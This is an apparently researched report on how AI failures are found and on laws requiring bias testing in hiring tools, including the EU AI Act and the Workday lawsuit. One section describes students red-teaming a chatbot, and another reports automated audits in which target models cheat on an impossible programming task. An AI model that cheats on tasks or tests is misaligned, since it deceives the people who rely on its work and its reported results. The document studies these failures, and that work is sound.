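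One approach on the list was to send the chatbot the same request from customers who differed in a single characteristic. With help, the students' average success rate rose from 4.0% of messages to 14.2%, and they tried an average of 3.3 kinds of attack instead of 2.5. But 35 of the 71 students found no failures in either session.

The suggestions influenced what the students wrote themselves. Messages they wrote without using a suggestion succeeded 12.9% of the time in the assisted session and 4.4% in the other, so some had probably learned from the examples. Others felt that the examples had narrowed their thinking. One student said that after using a few, "I started to write my own prompts that followed a similar style." An auditor who copies the assistant's style may also miss the same failures it does, which defeats part of the purpose of involving people.

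The students rarely corrected the other two assistants. The second one flagged a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, although only 51 of the students' messages had succeeded. In 96% of the flagged exchanges, the student recorded the same type of failure as the assistant. The students submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports without changing a word. These reports had a median length of 52 words, compared with 16 for those the students wrote alone, but they would mostly give developers the AI's opinion under a person's name.

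The study compared full assistance with none, so it can't show which assistant caused which effect. Experienced auditors might also defer less to the AI than students who had 12 minutes. Even so, the results suggest using AI to widen the search and having people record their own judgement before they see the AI's.

### Results that depend on the auditor's instructions

A developer or regulator may want a number from an automated audit, such as how often a model cheats. In October 2026 Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, found that the number can depend greatly on the background material the auditor receives. They used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model invents a situation, a second responds to it, and others score the response. In the main example, the target had an impossible programming task and the judges scored how far it cheated, from 1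 to 10. Each average covers about 20 audits:

| Auditor and target | No extra material | A real program's code | Records of the target in an earlier test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

The same version of Grok 4.5 therefore looked almost honest or thoroughly dishonest, depending on what the researchers had given the auditor. Most of the increase remained when the auditor received only a summary of the earlier test, with no records of the target's behaviour. The summary had probably shown the auditor what kind of situation to invent, and the auditor may have learned little about the target from the records. The increase disappeared when the researchers described cheating in different terms. For two other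 behaviours, obeying harmful instructions and giving in to a user's bad ideas, neither kind of material had a consistent effect.

A high score is useful to someone looking for unknown failures, whatever produced it, because it comes with examples that a person can check. But it is of little use as a measure of how common a failure is without the auditor's full instructions. A developer could also choose the material that gives the lowest score, which would be a new form of D-hacking. Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditor models first. They used only AI judges, which agreed only moderately, so some of the variation may come from the judges.

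### Recording failures and protecting the people who report them

A failure that one person finds can remain unknown to everyone else who uses the same system. Twitter, for instance, trained its cropping model on public eye-tracking data that other companies may also have used. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, collects cases in which an AI system allegedly harmed or nearly harmed someone. It groups reports about the same event so that developers can look up what has gone wrong with similar products. By 2025 it held more than a thousand incidents.

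The database relies largely on news coverage, so it is strongest on harms that a journalist or victim can see. It is much less likely to include a disparity like the one at pymetrics. The number of entries also depends on press attention, so it doesn't measure how common a failure is. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) instead records weaknesses in models and datasets, whether or not they have hurt anyone. Bias Buccaneers, a group that ran a later bounty, planned to pass its findings to AVID, according to a profile by the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation (OPSI).

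Outsiders who find a weakness may hesitate to report it. Many AI companies' terms of service forbid the probing that finds failures, so researchers risk losing their accounts or being sued. US copyright law also restricts bypassing technical controls, and in October 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research on the trustworthiness of generative AI.

Longpre and colleagues proposed a remedy in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), borrowing from computer security, where such reporting is routine. Their plan has three parts:

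- Researchers would use a standard form for flaws and follow agreed rules, such as protecting users' privacy.
- Developers would accept reports about many kinds of flaw, including bias, and offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules.
- A coordination centre would pass each report to every developer whose system might share the flaw.

The third part matters because the same weakness often appears in several companies' models, but a researcher usually tells only one company, and the others may never hear of it. Park and colleagues' interviews with four practitioners suggest an addition to the form. Besides what an audit had found, the practitioners wanted to know what it had covered and whether they could repeat a successful attack after a fix.

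By late 2026 adoption was partial and voluntary. OpenAI had a network of outside testers, and more than 2,000 people had attacked several companies' chatbots at a public event at the DEF CON hacking conference, but the companies had agreed to both. In January 2026 HackerOne, the firm that had handled entries to Twitter's bounty, published a standard safe harbour for AI research, which protects researchers only from companies that adopt it. The coordination centre seems to have remained a proposal.

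A safe harbour also helps only when outsiders can test the system. Anyone with an account could test Twitter's cropping, and anyone who paid could test the facial-analysis products. But nobody outside Amsterdam's government could submit a welfare application to Smart Check and see its score, and a job applicant sees at most one result from a hiring model. For systems like these, a promise not to sue helps little unless the developer or deployer also provides access or data.

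## Laws that require testing in New York City, Colorado and the European Union

When outsiders cannot access a system, legislators can order its developer or deployer to test it. New York City required this for hiring tools in 2021. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 against algorithmic discrimination in many kinds of decision, but in May 2026, before the law took effect, replaced it with one that requires no testing for bias. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to look for bias before release and to keep monitoring afterwards, but EU lawmakers have postponed these duties for hiring and welfare systems until December 2027. Of these testing requirements, only New York City's is in force as of December 2026.

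### New York City's yearly bias audit

Local Law 144 covers "automated employment decision tools", programs that use machine learning, statistical modelling or similar methods to help choose people for jobs or promotions. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers and employment agencies may use such a tool only if:

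- the tool has had a bias audit within one year of its use
- information about the audit is public
- candidates or employees have received certain notices.

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in January 2023, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July that year. Employers, not vendors, are responsible for having an independent auditor check their automated hiring and promotion tools for bias by race and sex. The audit does not have to cover age or disability. Employers that break the law face civil penalties.

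BABL AI's audit of pymetrics, an example of what job applicants can read, lists selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race and combinations of the two. Local Law 144 requires only that the audit take place and be public, whatever its result. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although the figure might help someone sue for discrimination.

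The city's rules also appear to let auditors pool applicants from all of a vendor's clients, as BABL AI did. Suppose a vendor's tool screens applicants for 100 positions, and each position has the same number of applicants, half from group A and half from group B. The tool selects 60% of both groups at 90 positions, but at the other ten it selects 60% of group A and only 30% of group B. The pooled impact ratio is 57% ÷ 60%, or 0.95. It would fall below 0.8 only if the tool selected group B at half the rate of group A at more than 40 of the 100 positions.

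The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that companies essentially decide for themselves whether their tools meet that description. An employer whose recruiters see a score but make the final choice might conclude that its tool is not covered.

### How few employers posted an audit

*Null Compliance* (2024) was the first large check of compliance. Its 155 student investigators looked up 391 employers as a prospective applicant might and recorded whether each had posted the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%).

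The other 373 employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may have used no such tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Others may have needed an audit and either skipped it or not published the results. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, because in each one the employer's website shows no audit.

The audits that employers do post are probably not typical either. According to Consumer Reports, the researchers thought employers were more likely to post favourable audits and withhold the rest, since other research suggested that many hiring tools fall short of the four-fifths rule. Publishing a disparity could lead to a lawsuit, so a company's lawyers might consider it safer to break Local Law 144 than to give a future plaintiff evidence.

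The published audits could then be very misleading. Suppose 200 employers commission audits, and half of the tools have an impact ratio below 0.8. If 16 employers with good results and 2 with bad ones post them, someone who judged hiring tools in general by the published audits would conclude that about 11% have a ratio below 0.8, rather than 50%.

### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of DCWP's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors reviewed 32 companies and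 found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas DCWP had found one. These figures suggest that the department's reviews missed problems that other officials could see. They do not show what share of companies broke the law, because the violations were only potential and one company may have accounted for several.

According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), DCWP had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI or post an audit. Applicants were then often unaware that a tool had screened them. This makes complaints a poor way to find violations, because applicants have little reason to complain about a tool they don't know was used.

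The audit made 13 recommendations, and DCWP committed to adopting most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools affect employees. Stronger enforcement should lead more employers to post audits, but if those audits pool data from different positions, they will still hide many of the disparities that the pymetrics study found by testing each position separately.

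### Colorado's duty of care and its repeal

Colorado's 2024 law, Senate Bill 24-205, required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and to tell the attorney general if they discovered that a system had caused it. The law also required impact assessments, but it did not prescribe a test.

The first two duties complemented each other. A duty to report discrimination, on its own, gives companies a reason not to look for it, since a company that never compares outcomes across groups has nothing to report. A duty of reasonable care weakens that incentive, because failing to run an obvious comparison might itself be careless.

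Colorado's AI Act never took effect. Legislators first delayed its start from February to 30 June 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado’s AI Landscape*). Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in federal court, which temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay it (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

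Byte Back (2026) reports that critics of the original law objected to its broad scope, its potential burden on Colorado businesses and the uncertainty about how to comply. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) adds that the changes came from a bipartisan committee, set up amid wider concern about overregulating AI. The complaint about uncertainty has some merit, because "reasonable care" does not specify which groups a company should compare or which measure of fairness it should use, and a system that satisfies one measure can fail another.

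DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that Colorado dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, along with the impact assessments. The main argument for keeping the duty is that companies hold the data needed to find a disparity, while the people affected usually don't. Colorado could have kept it and answered the complaint about uncertainty by specifying a test.

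### What Colorado will require from 2027

The new law covers technology that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires mainly information and a chance to challenge a decision:

| Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|
| Developer | Tell deployers about intended uses, types of training data, known limitations and risks, and how to monitor the system |
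| Developer | Notify deployers of important updates |
| Deployer | Notify people that it uses the technology in decisions about them |
| Deployer | Explain an unfavourable decision, and the technology's role in it, within 30 days |
| Deployer | On request, explain how to correct inaccurate personal data and offer human review, where commercially reasonable |
| Both | Keep records that demonstrate compliance for at least three years |

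Neither developers nor deployers have to compare outcomes between groups or report discrimination they discover. The developer's duty to disclose covers only known limitations, so a vendor that has never calculated selection rates for each position has no known disparity in those rates to disclose. The records don't have to include anyone's race or sex.

A human reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, must consider the relevant evidence and may not simply default to the system's output. These requirements are a sensible response to cases like the health-risk score, where doctors' judgement corrected little of the disparity. But a reviewer who sees only one person's case cannot tell whether the system treats that person's group worse.

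The explanations may help outsiders more than the human review does. People who receive an unfavourable decision can ask for the system's name, version and developer. Applicants rejected by several employers could learn that those employers all used the same vendor, which would otherwise be hard to find out. They would still need data on other applicants to show a disparity.

Some systems described in earlier sections would fall partly or wholly outside the law:

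- **Summaries.** The law excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review. In the experiment by Zollo and colleagues, biased summaries were enough to change whom a simulated manager interviewed.
- **Health care.** Most of the duties do not apply to health care providers covered by federal privacy law, except in employment decisions. A hospital using a risk score to choose patients for extra care would mainly have to give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technology.
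- **Fraud prevention.** The law excludes some technology used for this purpose, so it might not cover a welfare-fraud model like Smart Check.

Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. If a violation can be corrected, the company normally gets 60 days to do so before facing a lawsuit, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The Colorado General Assembly set aside $46,190 for enforcement in 2026–27, assuming the work would require an additional 0.4 of a full-time employee. Existing discrimination law still applies to developers and deployers, but the new law does not require anyone to produce the evidence that a person bringing a claim would need.

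### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The AI Act puts most of the duty to test on developers, which it calls providers. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits (listed in Annex III), and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I).

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for both types, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The main reasons it gives are delays in producing the technical standards that developers would follow to comply and in setting up the national authorities that would supervise them.

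A system already on the market when the requirements begin has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. An employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in 2028 that had never met the requirements, provided the vendor had released the same type and model before December 2027 and left its design unchanged. This gives vendors a reason to release products early and to avoid major redesigns, including some that might reduce bias. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

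### Testing before release and the use of sensitive data

Under the European Union's AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must identify its known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights before releasing it, and take steps to manage them. The developer must also examine the system's data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and have ways to detect, prevent and correct those biases. The results go into technical documentation for the authorities, whereas New York's audits are meant for the public.

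The Act sets no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, so a lot depends on the delayed standards. What counts as reasonably foreseeable also matters. A failure nobody has imagined probably doesn't count, but published research can make it foreseeable. After the pymetrics study, for example, a vendor would find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen disparities at individual positions.

Testing by race, religion or disability requires data that European privacy law treats as especially sensitive. The AI Act originally let developers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias, in exceptional cases. The 2026 regulation extended this permission to deployers, and to developers of other AI systems. Everyone who uses it must meet six conditions:

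1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to find and correct the bias.
2. Technical measures limit further use of the data and protect people's privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, under strict controls.
4. No other party receives or can access the data.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
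6. Its records explain why it needed the data.

The permission already applies, so developers can begin testing before the main requirements take effect. For deployers and for systems that are not high-risk, however, the European Union added that the permission "does not create any obligation" to look for bias.

Two of the conditions could make failures harder to find. The ban on sharing may make it hard for an employer that knows its applicants' ethnicity to combine that information with the scores its vendor holds. It would also complicate studies like the one of pymetrics, in which a company gave researchers its records. The duty to delete the data after correcting a bias could make it hard to check whether the correction worked. In Amsterdam, the reweighted model looked fair on one set of applications but showed disparities on the next, so the city needed group data after the correction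 too. A developer in that position might have to collect the data again or argue that it had not yet finished correcting the bias.

Deployers must monitor a high-risk system according to the developer's instructions and report risks they find. Public bodies and certain private companies, such as banks that score people's credit, must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. Amsterdam would have had to do this for Smart Check, but most private employers would not have to for a hiring tool.

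If a company turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, such as when an employer adapts a general chatbot to score CVs, that company takes on the developer's duties. The original developer must then tell it about "known limitations and failure modes", but can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. As in Colorado, the disclosure would not include failure modes the developer has not discovered.

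### Monitoring and incident reports in the EU

The AI Act adds two duties that apply after a system is released. One, in Article 72, requires developers to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime (SpringLex, *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers*, 2024). The data can come from deployers or other sources. Article 72 is the only provision in the three laws that clearly requires a developer to keep checking a system in use.

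The article does not specify which groups to compare, or whether to compare them for each job. The European Commission was going to set a binding template for monitoring plans, but the 2026 regulation replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Lawmakers wanted to let developers tailor the monitoring to their organisations, but a developer may choose an average that hides the disparity.

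The other duty applies when something has already gone wrong. "Serious incidents" include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, such as those against discrimination. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the process works as follows:

1. The developer reports the incident to the national authority as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or probably did, and at most 15 days after learning of it.
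2. The developer investigates, assesses the risk and takes corrective action. It may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause before telling the authority.
3. The authority takes appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.
4. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority also informs the public bodies that protect them, such as equality bodies.

The process works well for sudden, visible harms but less well for gaps in selection rates, which can be lawful if the employer has a good enough justification. A developer that found an impact ratio of 0.7 might not know whether the law had been broken. The 15-day period also starts only when the developer or deployer learns of the incident, which may never happen if nobody compares selection rates across groups.

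Guidance from the European Commission could settle some of these questions. It was due by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft that September (European Commission, 2025). The reporting rules kept their original start date of 2 August 2026, but the rules that define which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so in practice the duty to report covers little before then.

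### Whether these laws would have caught the known failures

A useful way to test these laws is to check whether they would catch the disparities at individual pymetrics positions, which disappeared when auditors pooled the results, and the bias in Amsterdam's pilot, which appeared only when the city tried the model on new applicants.

| Law | A disparity at individual positions | A disparity that appears after release |
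|---|---|---|
| New York City | Unlikely to catch it if the audit pools positions | Might catch it at the next yearly audit, if it affects the pooled ratio |
| Colorado, 2024 law (repealed) | Might have, if reasonable care included testing each position | Might have, if the company kept testing |
| Colorado, 2026 law | No duty to look | No duty to look |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Might catch it, depending on standards and guidance | Likely to catch it if the developer's monitoring compares groups |

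New York City's law missed adverse impact even though it worked as designed. BABL AI's audit under the city's rules passed pymetrics on pooled results, but the later study, whose data included the same year, found adverse impact in many individual positions.

The EU's approach is the most promising for a case like Amsterdam's. The city was both developer and deployer, so it would have had to assess the model's effects on fundamental rights and then monitor it in use. Monitoring by sex and nationality would probably have exposed the same problems as the pilot. It might still have missed the bias against parents, which the city had not thought to check for.

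Requiring an impact ratio for each position would fix the main weakness of New York's audit, but only for large employers. In the pymetrics data, 974 of the 1,746 positions had too little data on Black applicants to test, partly because most applicants had not reported their race. Auditors could combine similar jobs to get larger samples, but grouping by occupation hid nearly all of the adverse impact in that study. They could also combine several years of applications for the same job, which would keep the positions separate but leave a disparity undetected for longer.

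## The Workday lawsuit and the argument over who must look

Where no statute requires a test, people who think a hiring tool discriminated against them can still sue, and a court can order the company to hand over evidence. The best-known such lawsuit in the US is *Mobley v. Workday*, which Derek Mobley filed in February 2023 against a vendor whose software more than 11,500 organisations use. As of December 2026, no court has decided whether the software discriminates.

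### How a vendor can be liable

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. According to his complaint, he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 onwards, and every application failed. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability, and that they draw on pymetrics assessments. Workday told the court, without offering evidence, that the feature in question only connects employers to other companies' AI.

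The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because he had not adequately explained why discrimination law applied to a software vendor (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*). Mobley filed an amended complaint, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) submitted a brief in support.

In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the main claims proceed. The federal statutes apply to employers and define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Lin reasoned that a company becomes an agent when employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants, whether the company uses people or software to do it. A spreadsheet vendor would not be an agent if an employer used its software to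 sort applicants by birthdate and then removed everyone over 40, because the software would play no part in the hiring decision.

At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor that sells employers a tool that, without their knowledge, screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. It seemed to Lin that nobody would be liable if the vendor were not liable as an agent.

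Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because the complaint gave no facts suggesting that Workday wanted its tools to discriminate. Knowing about a disparity is not enough to prove intent. The surviving claims were for disparate impact, which requires no intent.

A judge has to accept a complaint's factual allegations as true at this stage, so the order establishes only that a vendor can be an agent. The evidence of a disparity was weak. Lin likened Mobley's rejections to those of a hundred similar applicants all rejected by one employer, but a hundred applications from one person share the same work history, so they are much weaker evidence about a group. Mobley's rejections were still enough to start discovery, in which plaintiffs can ask for better data.

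### The age-discrimination collective

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite other people to join the age claim. In a collective action of this kind, each person must opt in. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". To belong, a person must meet three conditions:

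- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- Workday passed the result to the employer or rejected the application automatically.

This definition can be hard to apply. One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job posting and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin left the two sides to work out which ratings count as a recommendation.

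Workday objected that hundreds of millions of people might join, because employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period. Lin answered that the size of an alleged wrong is no reason to keep its possible victims from hearing about the case. Workday also argued that the effects of its tools would vary between employers. Lin held that the plaintiffs could use statistics to prove a net effect across all employers, even if some showed no disparity.

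That reasoning makes it easier to bring a large case. But if pooling hid age disparities at Workday, as it hid racial disparities at pymetrics, a case based on the net effect could fail even though many older applicants had good claims about particular jobs.

In July 2025 Lin extended the collective to applicants screened by HiredScore, a company Workday had bought in 2024. HR Dive reported that a list of employers went to an administrator because Lin accepted that disclosing Workday's customer list could harm the company. More than 15,000 people have joined the collective. Mobley also asked to add three more plaintiffs, a sex-discrimination claim and claims under California law. Lin dismissed parts of the enlarged complaint in March 2026 but let the plaintiffs amend them. Bussing argues in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the order changed little.

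On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed the amended California claims to go ahead because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood write in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday can be directly liable under California law for what it does on an employer's behalf, whether or not the employer is also liable. Lin also allowed a disability claim from a plaintiff with asthma and a history of cancer, who alleges that the tools can treat medical leave as a sign of illness, making leave a proxy for disability (HR Dive). Lin struck out the theory that Workday is liable as a direct employer because it uses the tools to hire its own staff. The plaintiffs had added that theory without permission, so she did not decide whether it was right.

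The age claim could also fail on appeal, even if the data showed a disparate impact, because the parties dispute who can sue. Workday has cited decisions by two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country to argue that the age discrimination statute lets only employees, not job applicants, sue for disparate impact. Lin disagrees, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal on this point before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

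### The evidence a lawsuit can and cannot obtain

In discovery, the stage before trial, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other, a power that job applicants, journalists and academics otherwise lack. Discovery has already revealed which features Workday's customers can switch on, how one customer rates applicants, and that many of the employers in the case had none of the challenged features switched on.

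But in May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused two of the plaintiffs' most important requests, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. One was for Workday's own bias tests of Candidate Skills Match, including the data, code and results. Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protected them because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice. Lin upheld the ruling on 24 June, according to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter for defence lawyers.

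The plaintiffs also requested the customers' applicant data. Workday hosts the data, but Beeler found that Workday doesn't control them because it has no legal right to obtain them on demand. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. Beeler urged the two sides to cooperate. But she ordered Workday to hand over its government filings about its workforce, because it uses the same tools for its own hiring. Those filings could suggest what Workday knew about possible disparities, but one company's workforce is a poor guide to applicants at hundreds of others.

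The researchers who studied pymetrics had application records because the company volunteered them. Mobley's lawyers had more legal power than the researchers, but after more than three years of litigation they still had less useful data. The lawyers may be partly responsible for the delay. In January, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) criticised them for requesting six more months only a week before a major deadline, and questioned whether they could adequately represent so many people.

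### Workday's attempt to break up the case

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to dissolve the age collective and to refuse the plaintiffs' separate request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings, which contain Workday's arguments and not findings by the court:

- There is no evidence that Workday's AI scored most of the 15,000 people who joined.
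- Recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine Workday's role job by job.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained do not include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.
- The plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

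The last argument shows that the plaintiffs' stories prove little, but it doesn't show that the tools are fair. Most applications fail everywhere, so older applicants would report many rejections with or without a biased tool. The useful comparison is between the age gaps at the two sets of employers. Suppose the rates at which applicants advanced were these:

| | Under 40 | 40 and over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
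| Feature off | 30% | 25% | 5 points |
| Feature on | 30% | 18% | 12 points |

The extra seven points would be evidence against the feature, unless employers that switch it on differ from the others in some relevant way. Workday's customers could supply most of the records for such a study. Researchers would have to estimate age, perhaps from graduation years, as Lin suggested in 2025.

Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Mills (2026) notes in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that if she dissolves the collective, its members would have to sue individually. Few people could afford a statistical study to prove that they missed one interview because of a tool.

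### The three steps of a disparate-impact claim

The Supreme Court created the disparate-impact theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test for jobs to which neither was significantly related, and the requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately. The Court held the company liable even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Congress wrote the theory into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination by race and sex, in 1991. A claim that gets past the early stages now has three steps:

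1. The person suing shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative practice with a smaller disparity.

Each step requires evidence that the other side often holds. In the first, an applicant who sees only their own rejection can't calculate selection rates. In the second, an employer that bought a tool may have no evidence that the tool's scores predict good work. The third requires a less discriminatory alternative, which for an AI model usually means another model, and someone outside the company would have to build it without the training data.

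### The federal government's retreat

In April 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aimed to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Two years after supporting Mobley, the EEOC asked the Justice Department whether the EEOC's own rules on disparate impact were constitutional. The department answered on 9 June 2026 that they were not.

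The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results. Nearly every hiring practice affects some groups more than others, so an employer that fears a lawsuit has a reason to adjust its decisions by race. The office argues that because the government itself may not discriminate by race, it may not pressure employers to do so. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled that the city of New Haven had discriminated by discarding the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better.

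The office would keep disparate impact only as a way to "smoke out" practices that are likely to be intentionally discriminatory. It would make all three steps harder for the person suing. From the first complaint onwards, they would have to show that the practice itself, not some outside factor, caused the disparity. Employers would have to show only that the practice reasonably serves a valid purpose, and aptitude tests would count as job-related unless proven otherwise. An alternative practice would have to work equally well and cost no more.

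This reading is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the Court wrote that a lack of discriminatory intent "does not redeem" a practice that shuts people out. The office replies that Duke Power had segregated its jobs and introduced the test on the day Title VII took effect, so intent was at least a serious possibility. That may be true, but the Court didn't give that as its reason. The office also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 ruling that reinterpreted a voting rights law in a similar way. Justice Elena Kagan objected in dissent that the new test was comparable to requiring evidence of intent.

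The difference is large for AI systems because a model can find a proxy for race in how people play a game without anyone at the vendor intending it. Unknown failures are by definition unintended, so a rule based on signs of intent would excuse almost all of them.

The opinion also criticizes the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under these guidelines, an employer whose test has adverse impact must validate it by producing evidence that it measures something the job requires. The office calls the technical rules for validation "incomprehensible", according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). The complaint may be fair, but the rules gave employers a reason to find out whether a hiring test works. Neither study of pymetrics checked whether its games predict job performance, and under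 the office's reading an employer could rely on a presumption that they do.

The law itself has changed less than the headlines suggested:

| Question | Status |
|---|---|
| Is the opinion binding? | Only on the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* |
| Can people still sue employers? | Yes, Title VII is unchanged, as Zheliabovskii (2026), in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, points out |
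| Did the opinion repeal the guidelines? | No, according to the National Law Review's *Is Disparate Impact Dead?* (2026) |

EEOC Chair Andrea Lucas requested the opinion and welcomed it in the Justice Department's press release, which suggests that the agency will try to withdraw the guidelines. But Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal has criticised the agency's enforcement plan over biased AI tools, according to Epstein Becker Green.

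Mobley's case can continue because private plaintiffs brought it. The opinion interprets Title VII, so it bears on the federal race and sex claims but not directly on the age and disability claims, which rest on other statutes. Courts may still adopt its reasoning. More immediately, the EEOC, which can investigate an employer before anyone has enough evidence to sue, no longer uses the theory best suited to unintended failures.

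Some states are moving the other way. According to Mills, Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 has barred employers since 1 October 2026 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. But this bar helps only people who already have evidence of discrimination, and it does not by itself require employers to look for any.

### Who is in a position to look

The companies and people who might search for failures each see a different part of the problem:

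| | What they can see | What they usually lack |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, its training data and often results from many clients | Applicants' race or age, and what happens after the recommendation |
| Deployer | Its own applicants, its decisions and how the people it hires perform | Access to the model, other employers' results and large samples |
| Regulator | Anything it can legally demand | Staff, and a way to know which company to investigate |
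| Outsiders | Problems that insiders did not think of | Access to systems that are not public |

A common legal principle is that whoever could have prevented a harm at the lowest cost should be held responsible for it. For hiring software, that is often the vendor. pymetrics could have compared selection rates across hundreds of positions with one program, while each of its 156 clients would have had to repeat the work, many with too few applicants for a meaningful comparison.

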